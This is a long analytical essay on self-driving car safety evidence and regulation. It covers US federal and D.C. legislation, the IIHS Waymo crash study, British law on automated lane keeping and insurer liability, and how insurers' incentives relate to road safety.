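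Unlike a crash record, a safety case can be ready before the car goes on the road, and it can explain how the car handles rare hazards. But it can't rely on crash statistics alone. Human drivers have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles of city driving, so a company would need about 150 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate. New developers don't have that many miles, so their safety cases would depend on simulations, track tests and milder crashes. Those are legitimate evidence, but interpreting them takes a lot of judgment, so it is important that somebody other than the manufacturer checks them.

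The draft's preemption clause caused the most trouble. Normally, a federal standard displaces state standards on the same subject. Under the draft, a company's own safety case would displace them, with no federal performance standard for automated driving in place. Brooks argued that the draft "turns this model on its head" and that its wording could cover traffic law, insurance, licensing and crash investigations as well as vehicle design. He also thought the clause meant to preserve people's right to sue was too ambiguous to do so.

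Latta said at the hearing that he did not intend to upset state and local laws on matters such as traffic and licensing. But courts interpret the text of a statute, and the draft covered "any law rule, regulation, requirement, standard, or other provision" that limited the introduction of automated driving. Narrower wording would have answered the objection better than his assurance did.

On February 10, a panel of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12–11 to advance the bill. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a bipartisan law. Smart Cities Dive reported that opponents objected to the preemption clause and to the limited data that companies would have to provide.

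### The industry's evidence

Six days before that vote, Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, made the case for federal legislation to the Senate Commerce Committee. Farrah (2026) argued that American companies were competing with China without a federal policy, and that leaving the matter to the states would help China. His safety evidence included Swiss Re's first study and Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers.

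Nearly all the real-world driving results Farrah cited were Waymo's. His association has more than 30 members, including truck developers, carmakers and delivery companies, and he spoke of the safety of "AVs" in general. He said members had driven over 145 million automated miles, but mileage without crash counts does not measure safety. The proposed law would apply to all these companies, so the senators also needed evidence about those other than Waymo.

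Some of the numbers also depend on the benchmark. Farrah said that human drivers in San Francisco had 8.04 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.87, a reduction of 89%. Against the human rate of 1.27 that IIHS later published, which is probably too low because it includes the suburbs, Waymo's reduction would be only 31%. Legislators who heard only the 89% figure would not have known that another benchmark could give a much smaller reduction.

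The association also credited Waymo with saving San Francisco $71 million over 29.88 million miles, or $2.38 a mile. Elsewhere, Farrah put the total harm from American crashes in 2019 at $1.37 trillion. Americans drove roughly 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the harm averaged about 42 cents a mile. The claimed saving is more than five times that average and needs more explanation than he gave, even though city streets have more crashes than the average road.

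Another of his figures came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which estimated that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with automated vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths over three years, and replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Ten times as many replacements would thus save only about three times as many lives. This makes sense if the most dangerous drivers switch first, but they might not. People who drive drunk because it is cheap and convenient, for example, may be among the last to give up their cars.

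Farrah also told the senators that over 55% of people injured or killed on the roads had tested positive for alcohol or another drug. The NHTSA study he cited covered only seriously or fatally injured road users, a much smaller group, and not all of them were driving. A positive test does not establish that a drug impaired the person.

The testimony used the most favorable figures available and applied them to an entire industry. This doesn't undermine the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often, which IIHS has since supported with its own method.

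### Insurers and the AV Safety Data Act

The insurers' association NAMIC (2026), whose members write 53% of American car insurance, submitted a statement to the same Senate hearing. NAMIC says it financially supports IIHS. It backed driverless cars that improve safety, but wanted any preemption clause to be "as narrowly tailored as possible".

The proposed division of power is close to the traditional one. The federal government would regulate vehicle design, safety performance and data integrity. States and cities would keep control of registration, licensing, rules for operating on the road, insurance and liability. NAMIC pointed out that state traffic and insurance codes assume that a person behind the wheel is driving. Rewriting those codes will be complicated, and a crash between a driverless car and a human driver may involve several insurance policies. A federal law that removed the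 state rules without replacing them would leave insurers and injured people unsure who had to pay.

NAMIC also supported the AV Safety Data Act (H.R. 4376). The bill would write NHTSA's crash reporting requirements into law. It would also require companies to report their vehicles' mileage on public roads, unplanned stops, and cases in which the vehicles affected police, emergency services or public transit.

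The Center for Auto Safety supported it too. Brooks noted that the SGO is only an administrative order, which NHTSA can change, as it did in 2025, or revoke at any time. He argued that the SELF DRIVE draft would require less crash reporting than the SGO and let manufacturers hide the details.

The AV Safety Data Act would address the biggest gap in the IIHS study, the lack of mileage from companies other than Waymo. NAMIC says the act would require companies to report their total miles, whereas IIHS asked for monthly figures by location. If the law required only a total, researchers could calculate a crash rate for each company but could not compare it fairly with the rate for human drivers in the same places. They would still need the cleaner records and standard codes that IIHS requested.

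The data on unplanned stops would be new, and IIHS did not ask for them. A stopped car may block a fire engine without hitting anything, so crash rates do not include the incident. With reports of such stops, a city could see whether the problem was growing. The reports would not immediately show whether driverless cars obstruct traffic more often than people do, because nobody counts how often human drivers cause similar obstructions, such as by double-parking in front of a fire station.

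### What the House committees approved

On May 21, 2026, the full Energy and Commerce Committee approved a different bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which it intended as the vehicle safety section of a larger transportation package. The SELF DRIVE Act would naturally have been part of this bill. But the members had not agreed on driverless cars, and they approved the bill without any major provisions on them, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The committee's leaders said they would keep trying to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final package.

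| Bill | Main provisions on automation | Progress in the House |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Safety cases for driverless cars; limits on state and local rules | Advanced 12–11 on February 10 |
| AV Safety Data Act | Mandatory reports of mileage, crashes and unplanned stops | Introduced |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | Information for drivers about partial automation; penalties for misleading claims | Approved in committee on May 21 |
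| BUILD America 250 Act | Federal framework for driverless trucks and buses | Approved in committee on May 22, 62–2 |

The provisions that did get through dealt mostly with partial automation. ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) lists a requirement that owners' manuals explain a system's capabilities, its limits and the driver's responsibilities. The Federal Trade Commission would penalize carmakers that made misleading claims about such systems. Another section would require automatic braking that responds to bicycles and motorcycles.

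These provisions match some of IIHS's older complaints. In 2019 it had published a survey linking names such as "Autopilot" to mistaken beliefs about what the systems could do, and Kidd had asked federal agencies to curb exaggerated advertising. But an explanation in a manual does little to stop a driver from reading a phone on the freeway. The IIHS ratings are based on the more realistic assumption that drivers will lose concentration whatever they have been told, so the car has to detect it. Brooks wanted Congress to regulate Level 2 systems directly, and said they had been implicated in far more deaths and injuries than all the higher levels combined. That comparison uses totals, and there are many more Level 2 cars, but it is a fair argument about where regulators could prevent the most harm now.

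The House Transportation Committee found it easier to agree on trucks. Its bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard requiring manufacturers to show that their automated trucks were at least as safe as human-driven ones. School buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials would need a human operator on board. Peters and colleagues report that the bill would apply the existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws to automated trucks rather than create a new kind of preemption.

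The 62–2 vote overstates support for driverless trucks, because members were voting on a five-year, $580 billion bill that also paid for roads and transit. Still, Congress has made more progress on trucks than on taxis, which is odd because the IIHS and Swiss Re studies cover Waymo's cars on city streets and provide no evidence about automated trucks on interstates. The reason is probably that the federal government already regulates the safety of interstate trucking, and that the truck bill, unlike the SELF DRIVE draft, pairs preemption with a federal standard.

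The whole transportation package missed its original deadline of September 30. APTA, the public transit industry's association, reported that Congress extended the existing law to December 11 (*Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to reject the new bill (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act therefore entered December without the bipartisan agreement its sponsors wanted, and its most likely route into law was the unfinished package.

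### NHTSA's brake pedals and driving tests

NHTSA can change its own rules without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. The cars would still have to stop as well as other cars do. The change would help Tesla, which plans to sell a robotaxi without manual controls. The agency is also considering similar changes to the rules on mirrors.

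Leaving out the pedals is reasonable in a car with no human driver, since pedals that nobody presses do nothing for safety. But it removes a fallback, because firefighters or police who need to move a stalled car can't get in and drive it away.

NHTSA has already proposed removing old requirements, but it is still planning new standards for how automated cars behave. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to identify "behavioral competencies", write tests for them, and finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first federal standards for automated vehicles' competency.

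The incidents behind the plan show why a low crash rate is not enough. Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. They had also driven through construction zones at speed, after which the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service, Claims Journal reported in July. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, but usually no child is crossing, so a car could do it many times without crashing and the IIHS study would not detect the problem. A driving test would detect it, and could do so before the car carried passengers. Kidd made much the same demand in 2024, when he wanted companies to prove that their cars would brake for children.

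### How people used the Waymo study

IIHS published its study in July 2026, while these arguments were going on. On July 23, GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, issued a statement in which its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said the research showed that "progress, not perfection" should be the standard for automated vehicles. He warned officials against overreacting to "a single viral video".

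The statement reported the main result accurately. It attributed the 68% reduction to Waymo alone, and specified that the figure referred to police-reportable crashes per mile. But it left out every important qualification:

- The result depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes to count.
- It does not cover freeways or snow.
- The mileage was too low to compare deaths, yet the statement began with the 36,000 people whom human drivers kill each year.
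- The human drivers in the comparison were not simply "the people driving around" the Waymos, as Adkins put it, but came from a wider area.

The third omission matters most because putting the annual death toll next to the 68% encourages readers to conclude that these cars would prevent two-thirds of road deaths. They might prevent more or fewer, but the study can't show which. The last omission probably made Waymo look worse, so dropping the caveats did not always exaggerate its advantage.

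GHSA was right that one video is poor evidence about a fleet, but officials also have to deal with recurring problems that crash rates leave out. On July 28, five days after the statement, Representative Kevin Mullin of California announced a bill to set national procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, reports that the bill followed incidents in which Waymos had delayed emergency responders and made large traffic jams worse. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that the city was taking similar complaints to Washington that week, after jams on July 4 and malfunctions during power outages.

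These complaints are compatible with the IIHS result. A fleet can have few crashes and still stop in the road when the traffic lights fail. If a stopped car delays an ambulance and the patient dies as a result, the death will not appear in any crash database. Supporters cited a real reduction in crashes, but that figure was never meant to measure the harms critics described, which were also real.

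### The vote in Washington, D.C.

Charles Allen, chair of the D.C. Council's transportation committee, proposed a bill to allow driverless taxis in the District. More than 80 people and organizations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July, the same month that IIHS published its study.

*DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the main changes in the revised bill that Allen released in November. Rideshare drivers and contractors who maintain the automated cars would gain the right to bargain collectively. Each company could run at most 200 vehicles and would have a deadline for providing wheelchair access. City officials could limit the hours of the remote staff who assist the cars and require those staff to hold driver's licenses.

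Despite the concessions, Allen's own committee killed the bill on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate about both job losses and public safety, but its headline mentions only the workforce. Allen's revisions also offered more to drivers than to people worried about crashes. Jobs therefore seem to have mattered more than crash evidence, though members may have had several reasons for their votes.

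The size of the likely benefit may help to explain this. If one company's 200 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, replacing 10 million miles of human driving in all, Waymo's cars would be in about 28 fewer police-reportable crashes a year at the rates in the IIHS study. That is worth having, but the people spared would never know it, so they would not speak up for it at a hearing as drivers who expect to lose work can speak against it.

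The SELF DRIVE Act could make such votes irrelevant. If its January wording became law and applied to the District as it would to a state, a company with a safety case could argue that the Council had no power to keep its cars out. The Council would also lose its leverage to demand a fleet cap or bargaining rights in exchange for permission. Preemption would settle disputes about safety, and also those about jobs and street space, which the crash studies don't cover.

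## British insurers and the legal definition of self-driving

In Britain, if a car crashes while legally driving itself, its insurer pays the victims first and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The definition of "self-driving" therefore affects what insurers owe. In 2020 and 2021, insurers argued with the government over the first technology likely to meet that definition, a system that drives a car through motorway traffic jams.

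### Thatcham Research and the ABI

Motor insurers founded Thatcham Research in 1969, mainly to contain the cost of claims while maintaining safety standards. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Thatcham Research* describes it as Britain's only nonprofit research center funded by insurers. About 92% of British insurers are members, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company that works with Thatcham. According to Commercial Motor's *What is Thatcham?*, the Association of British Insurers (ABI) and an association of Lloyd's motor underwriters jointly owned the center in 2001, and a levy on motor insurers paid part of its costs. Thatcham also helped found RCAR, the international network that IIHS later joined.

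The ABI is the insurers' trade association, funded by its members, and it lobbies on their behalf. Thatcham runs the ABI's Group Rating system, which gives insurers an advisory rating of each car model's relative risk. Thatcham and the ABI campaigned together on automated driving, so Thatcham's research is less clearly separate from lobbying than IIHS's is.

### How the 2018 Act decides who pays

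British law requires drivers to have insurance so that crash victims get compensation quickly. This works well when a driver is at fault, but a car that drives itself may hurt someone without any negligence by the person inside. The victim might then have to sue a manufacturer. UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with this problem in three steps:

1. The transport secretary lists the vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves in at least some situations. A vehicle is "driving itself" if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.
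2. If a listed, insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property. The car need only have caused part of the accident.
3. Once a court, an arbitrator or an agreement has settled the amount, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

Suppose a listed car injures a motorcyclist who was a quarter to blame and whose losses come to £100,000. Under the Act, the insurer pays £75,000, so the motorcyclist doesn't have to sue the manufacturer. The insurer can recover this money from the manufacturer only if the manufacturer would have been liable to the motorcyclist, which usually means proving that the car was defective. If the insurer can't prove it, the insurer bears the cost.

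The person in the driver's seat can claim too. Compulsory insurance does not normally cover drivers for injuries they cause themselves, so this is an extra liability for insurers. But the insurer owes nothing to a person whose negligence in letting the car drive itself was the sole cause of the accident. A policy can also exclude an insured person's losses caused by forbidden software changes, or by failure to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

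These provisions took effect on April 21, 2021. They apply everywhere in the United Kingdom except Northern Ireland, according to the legal scholar Goudkamp.

Once ministers list a car as self-driving, its driver may also stop watching the road. If the car isn't ready, its insurer will face more claims and will have to prove a defect to get its money back. Insurers therefore had a financial reason to want a strict definition, as well as any concern for safety.

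Insurers also need to know who was driving when the car crashed. According to the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021), a car stops "driving itself" when the driver takes over or when the time allowed to respond to its takeover request runs out. If the driver has ten seconds and doesn't take over, a crash nine seconds after the request falls under the 2018 Act, while a crash after eleven seconds is legally the driver's. The insurer would probably have to compensate other people in both cases, but in the second it would not normally owe its own driver anything for injuries and would have a weaker claim against the manufacturer. Witnesses can't settle a two-second difference, so the insurer needs the car's records.

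### The plan for motorway traffic jams

An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed without the driver's supervision. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver must take over on request. A United Nations regulation adopted in June 2020 allowed it only at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

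In August 2020 the British government asked for evidence on whether to treat cars with an Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS) as self-driving under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and whether to allow the system at up to 70 mph. According to the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), the system prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds stronger warnings, such as a vibrating seat, within four seconds. If the driver has still not responded after at least ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and stops in its lane.

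The department proposed two tests for deciding whether a car drives itself. Under the "control test", the person must not be steering or controlling the speed. Under the "monitoring test", the car must do the following without supervision:

- obey the traffic rules;
- avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid;
- treat other road users with reasonable consideration;
- avoid putting itself where it would cause a collision;
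- recognize when it is outside the conditions it was designed for.

The department's first assessment was that ALKS could meet both tests.

### What the insurers objected to

In October 2020, Thatcham and the ABI said that the government's plan would put lives at risk and that ALKS was "assisted driving", which needs an attentive driver. Thatcham Research's *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans* (2020) sets out their case. The table compares their case with the UN rules and the government's position.

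| Problem | Thatcham and the ABI | UN rules and the government |
|---|---|---|
| Debris on the road | The sensors may miss it, and the car can't change lanes to avoid it; debris caused 11 serious motorway accidents in 2019 | The car must brake for an imminent collision and may steer around an obstacle within its lane |
| A person getting out of a broken-down car | An attentive driver would slow down or move over; the system must stay in its lane | The same emergency response |
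| A lane closed by a red X | The car may not recognize the sign, or may stop beneath it; driving in closed lanes caused 70 accidents in 2019 | Each system must be able to recognize British signs |
| Handover | Drivers need more than 15 seconds to react properly; the sensors give about four | At least ten seconds, then a stop in the lane |

The insurers' handover argument was strong against 70 mph but much weaker against 37 mph. Thatcham said current sensors could interpret the road up to about 120 meters ahead. At 70 mph, a car covers that distance in 3.8 seconds. It would need about 122 meters to stop if it braked at 4 meters per second squared, the normal limit when the driver fails to respond, so it could avoid an obstacle only by braking harder. At 37 mph, it has more than seven seconds and could stop in about 34 meters. The insurers also said a driver would need 500 meters more than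 the sensors provided, but a car at 70 mph travels about 470 meters in 15 seconds, so the shortfall is nearer 350 meters.

A longer handover would not solve the problem of debris, because the car can brake by itself for an obstacle its sensors detect and will never alert the driver to one they miss. The insurers' most important point was therefore about detection, and it applied at any speed. But they did not say how often ALKS would fail in the scenarios they described, so their evidence did not show whether the system would crash more or less often than people do in traffic jams.

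Thatcham and the ABI also said that ALKS met only two of the 12 principles for safe automated driving that they had published in 2019. Thatcham said the principles included training drivers inside the car, restricting the system to motorways, and clearly displaying whether the car or the person was responsible. These requirements are sensible, but the insurers wrote the list, so the low score mainly confirms that they disagreed with the government.

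### What the carmakers said, and what ministers decided

The Department for Transport received 186 responses. About 41% of respondents had concerns about automatically treating every approved ALKS car as self-driving, while 33% did not. Nine of the 12 insurance companies that responded opposed the plan for 70 mph, and none supported it.

Manufacturers generally thought the government's tests were adequate. They supported higher speeds but wanted to achieve them by changing the UN rules. But they also said drivers should stay aware enough to respond to "extraordinary external conditions", and some wanted to make "vigilance" part of the driver's remaining responsibility. The department noted that this seemed to imply that drivers still had to monitor the road. That would conflict with the 2018 Act, under which a car that needs monitoring is not self-driving.

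On April 28, 2021, the government announced that it expected to classify ALKS cars as self-driving. In the Department for Transport's *Government paves the way for self-driving vehicles on UK roads* (2021), Mike Hawes, head of the carmakers' association SMMT, welcomed the decision and said that automated driving could prevent 47,000 serious accidents and save 3,900 lives over ten years by reducing human error. The forecast covered automated driving systems in general, and a system confined to motorway traffic jams could deliver only a small part of that benefit. The forecast also relied on the kind of reasoning behind the American 94% figure, which leaves out the new errors a machine might make.

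The insurers lost the main argument but got some of what they wanted. Ministers kept the 37 mph limit and commissioned research on higher speeds. They also decided to list each model individually after approval, so that they could consider new evidence before listing it. The criteria in the two tests stayed the same. Thatcham and the ABI were not satisfied. According to Wheels Within Wales' *Government misguided by science of assisted driving*, Matthew Avery, Thatcham's research director, said much work remained before any vehicle could count as automated.

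The decision had little immediate effect, because there was no approved car to list when the 2018 Act's insurance rules took effect that month. Neither side in the argument could cite crash records or claims because nobody could yet buy such a car in Britain.

### A "careful and competent" driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on May 20, 2024, and sets out a fuller system for authorizing vehicles. To pass its "self-driving test", a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings, ready to intervene immediately. The transport secretary must assess each vehicle for particular places and circumstances, so a car could qualify on motorways but not in towns.

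Ministers must also write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. In 2020, the monitoring test's similarly worded criterion drew more comments than any other, mostly because it is hard to assess objectively.

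American data give a rough idea of the difference between careful and average drivers. Waymo's trained staff, driving by hand, had 34% fewer property damage claims than ordinary drivers. If careful drivers also had 34% fewer police-reportable crashes, the human rate in the 2026 IIHS study would fall from 4.06 to about 2.7 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would then be about 52% lower than the human rate, instead of 68%. By this estimate Waymo would still meet the standard, but a company whose cars crashed 20% less often than the average driver would not.

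The Act also requires every authorized vehicle to have an "authorized self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it up to the standard. If the vehicle can travel without anyone ready to take over, ministers can also require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The entity and any such operator must be of good repute and financially sound. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorization if the vehicle commits a traffic offense.

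Some of the Act's provisions address the insurers' complaints about handover. The person must have enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. The Act doesn't specify how long is enough, so the dispute over ten or 15 seconds could return when ministers write the detailed requirements.

Under sections 78 and 79 of the Act, ministers can reserve particular terms for authorized vehicles, and companies may not promote other vehicles in ways likely to confuse people about whether the vehicles can drive themselves. The need for regulatory approval gives carmakers a further reason to choose modest names. In November 2026 Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking approval for the system, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026). Thatcham had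 wanted the same term, "assisted driving", used for ALKS.

### Permits and pilots in 2026

Under the 2024 Act, ministers can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK supported them in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). After MPs later debated the safety of automated vehicles, the Institute of the Motor Industry called for the rules to require qualified technicians, as Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*.

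Taxis have a separate permit process. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver. But Uber and the British company Wayve used ordinary private hire licenses when they began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. These rides don't test the 2018 Act's rule that the insurer pays first, because a person still has to monitor the car.

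The national government issues the permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. London therefore has the kind of local veto that the SELF DRIVE draft could take away from American cities. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, attributes the delay to infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall.

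In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that operators based their safety claims on results from American cities. The committee was unconvinced that those results would carry over to London's complex roads. Its doubt is reasonable, because Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers varied widely even among four American cities, and IIHS has no data on how Waymo's cars handle London's streets. The committee also wanted the government to transfer licensing power for these services to TfL.

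### What insurers got on data

The 2018 Act made insurers pay first but gave them no right to the data they would need to recover the money. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that the Act does not cover data recording or access. Ministers apparently wanted to avoid rules that might conflict with later international ones. Germany had already required automated cars to record whether the person or the system was in control.

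The UN rules for ALKS require cars to record when the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency maneuver or detects a collision. But national law determines who can access these records. In the government's 2020 consultation, respondents most often suggested that insurers should have access. Investigators also wanted records of whether the driver was paying attention, which the rules do not require.

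In April 2021 the government promised to help insurers and manufacturers agree on data, calling access "essential". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022), which review the law for the government, also consulted on a duty to give data to insurers and on storing the data for three years. Injury claims in Britain can usually be brought for three years, so deleting the records earlier could leave an insurer facing a claim without the evidence to pass it on to another party.

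Under the 2024 Act, ministers may require the companies responsible for automated vehicles to share information with private businesses, including insurers, and must specify the purpose. The Act gives insurers no right of their own to this information. A briefing by PACTS (2024), a parliamentary advisory body on transport safety, says that the Act "mandates" data sharing, but under section 14 the requirements only "may" include it. The data insurers receive will depend on regulations covering what companies must share, how quickly they must share it and how long they must keep it.

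### Why the American argument is different

No American federal law requires a self-driving car's insurer to pay the injured person first. State law determines who is liable, and the injured person may have to show that a driver was negligent or that the car was defective. The level of automation can matter as evidence, but classifying a car at a particular level does not trigger payment the way listing does in Britain. American insurers therefore have less reason than British insurers to dispute the definition of self-driving.

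American insurers have concentrated on data and preemption. British insurers did not have to dispute preemption, because Parliament decided both which vehicles could drive themselves and who would pay for crashes.

American and British insurers both want data that manufacturers hold, but partly for different purposes. NAMIC has emphasized claims data for setting prices. A British insurer also needs records of individual crashes, because it may have already paid the victim, and the crash record may be its only evidence that the manufacturer should reimburse it.

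## Where insurers' interests match those of road users and where they part

Car insurers and road users both want to avoid crashes. This shared interest is the best reason to expect useful safety research from insurers. But insurers pay for only part of the harm crashes cause, and their income depends on a risk that driverless cars could greatly reduce. Some of their interests in automated driving therefore conflict with each other.

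### Why insurers pay to prevent crashes

Economists have long worried that insurance makes people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem they call moral hazard. There is evidence of it on the roads. Noked (2010), in *Providing a Corrective Subsidy to Insurers for Success in Reducing Traffic Accidents*, cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia of American states that made car insurance compulsory. The study found that deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point drop in the share of uninsured drivers.

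The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can counteract moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, and sometimes regulate behavior better than governments do. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer pays for covered losses, so it saves money by preventing them. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, charge lower premiums and win customers from competitors. Ben-Shahar and Logue give IIHS as an example, because its ratings help buyers choose safer cars and push manufacturers to improve them. The Cato Institute published a shorter version of their argument.

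Competition makes it harder to pay for research, though. If an insurer with a tenth of the market paid for a study that made every car safer, its competitors would get nine-tenths of the savings. IIHS avoids this because nearly all car insurers fund it in proportion to their premiums. American insurers cover more than 250 million vehicles, according to NAMIC's *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), so the institute's 2024 budget of $34.4 million came to about 14 cents a vehicle. If claims cost $500 per vehicle a year, IIHS would pay for itself by preventing 0.03% of them.

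### The fight over airbags

Insurers' best-known defense of a safety rule ended in the Supreme Court, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. According to the Court's opinion (White, 1983), the Department of Transportation issued a rule in 1967 requiring seat belts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. These were airbags and automatic belts that stay attached to the door and close around the occupant. A 1977 version of the rule required one or the other in all new cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

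In 1981 NHTSA repealed its requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. By then carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and people could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off. The agency concluded that the benefit might be too small to justify a cost of about $1 billion. State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers challenged the repeal and won. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags, since it still believed they worked. Five also thought the agency had been too quick to dismiss automatic belts.

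The Court sent the matter back to the agency rather than ordering carmakers to install airbags. The government then required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. NAMIC cites a federal estimate that airbag requirements have saved more than 70,000 lives.

FEE, a free-market think tank, pointed out that airbags would save insurers millions of dollars in claims, while carmakers and their customers would pay for the equipment. In this case, airbags saved lives as well as insurers' money, so the insurers' financial motive is not an argument against the airbag rule.

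*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers strongly supported airbags but not seat belts, because repairing a car after its airbag had gone off cost so much that insurers wrote the car off. On this theory, insurers preferred the predictable cost of a written-off car to the unpredictable cost of an injury. The court case does not fit this theory well, because State Farm and its allies argued that the rule would substantially increase seat belt use. NAMIC also says that insurers joined consumer groups nearly four decades ago to support state seat belt laws.

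### Fewer claims now, smaller premiums later

Avraham and Porat have a stronger argument about the industry as a whole. Each insurer gains by reducing its own customers' risks this year, but insurers as a group need some risk to have anything to sell.

Suppose 5% of an insurer's customers make a claim each year and the average claim costs $10,000. Expected claims are $500 per customer. If other costs and profit take up 30% of the premium, the premium is $500 ÷ 0.70, or about $714. If profit is 5% of the premium, the insurer earns about $36 per customer. Now suppose a new brake halves the number of claims.

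| Per customer per year | Before | Just after | Once competition has lowered prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| Premium | $714 | $714 | $357 |
| Profit | $36 | $286 | $18 |

In the long run, drivers get the savings and the insurer's profit halves. But the insurer gains first, and one year of $250 savings equals 14 years of later losing $18 annually, so an insurer would have to be unusually patient to oppose the brake. In practice, the premium would also fall by less than half, because costs such as billing do not shrink with claims.

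Insurers can also benefit from lower prices. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that cheaper cover can attract more customers, and that insurers can profit from a fall in claims if they predict it. Trout adds that mutual insurers have a simpler reason to reduce losses, because their policyholders own them and benefit from lower premiums. State Farm, which brought the 1983 case, is a mutual, and so are many of the other insurers that fund IIHS.

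Avraham and Porat describe a possible incentive for insurers to keep the roads dangerous, but the record of IIHS is poor evidence that insurers act on it. Almost the whole industry funds the institute, so it would be a convenient place to coordinate such an effort. Instead, it has spent decades making crashes rarer and less harmful, and has pressed regulators to do the same.

### When a death costs no more than a car

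Policy limits create a more serious mismatch. In Mississippi, a driver with the minimum insurance has $25,000 of cover for any one person's injuries and $25,000 for property damage. If the driver kills a pedestrian, the liability cover pays at most $25,000, the same as for destroying a $25,000 car.

Noked reports that NHTSA, in its estimates for 2000, put the nonmonetary loss from a death at $2.4 million. That is 96 times the limit of the Mississippi policy, and inflation alone would make the figure higher today. Drivers can buy more cover than the minimum, but rarely enough to match NHTSA's figure.

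Suppose two safety features cost the same, but one prevents a single death and the other prevents 20 minor collisions costing $3,000 each. If drivers carry only minimum policies, the first saves insurers $25,000 and the second saves them $60,000. On NHTSA's old figure, however, the first is worth at least 40 times as much to society.

Noked put the annual harm from American crashes at $231 billion, or $433 billion including pain and loss of life, and the amount covered by insurance at about $100 billion. Insurers therefore bore between 23% and 43% of the harm, and had no financial reason to pay for a precaution that cost more than their share of the benefit.

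Noked proposed that the government subsidize insurers whose customers have fewer crashes than expected. An article from the Centre for Independent Studies (2017), an Australian think tank, also argued that insurers could do a lot more for road safety if they had better incentives, though it called this a hypothesis.

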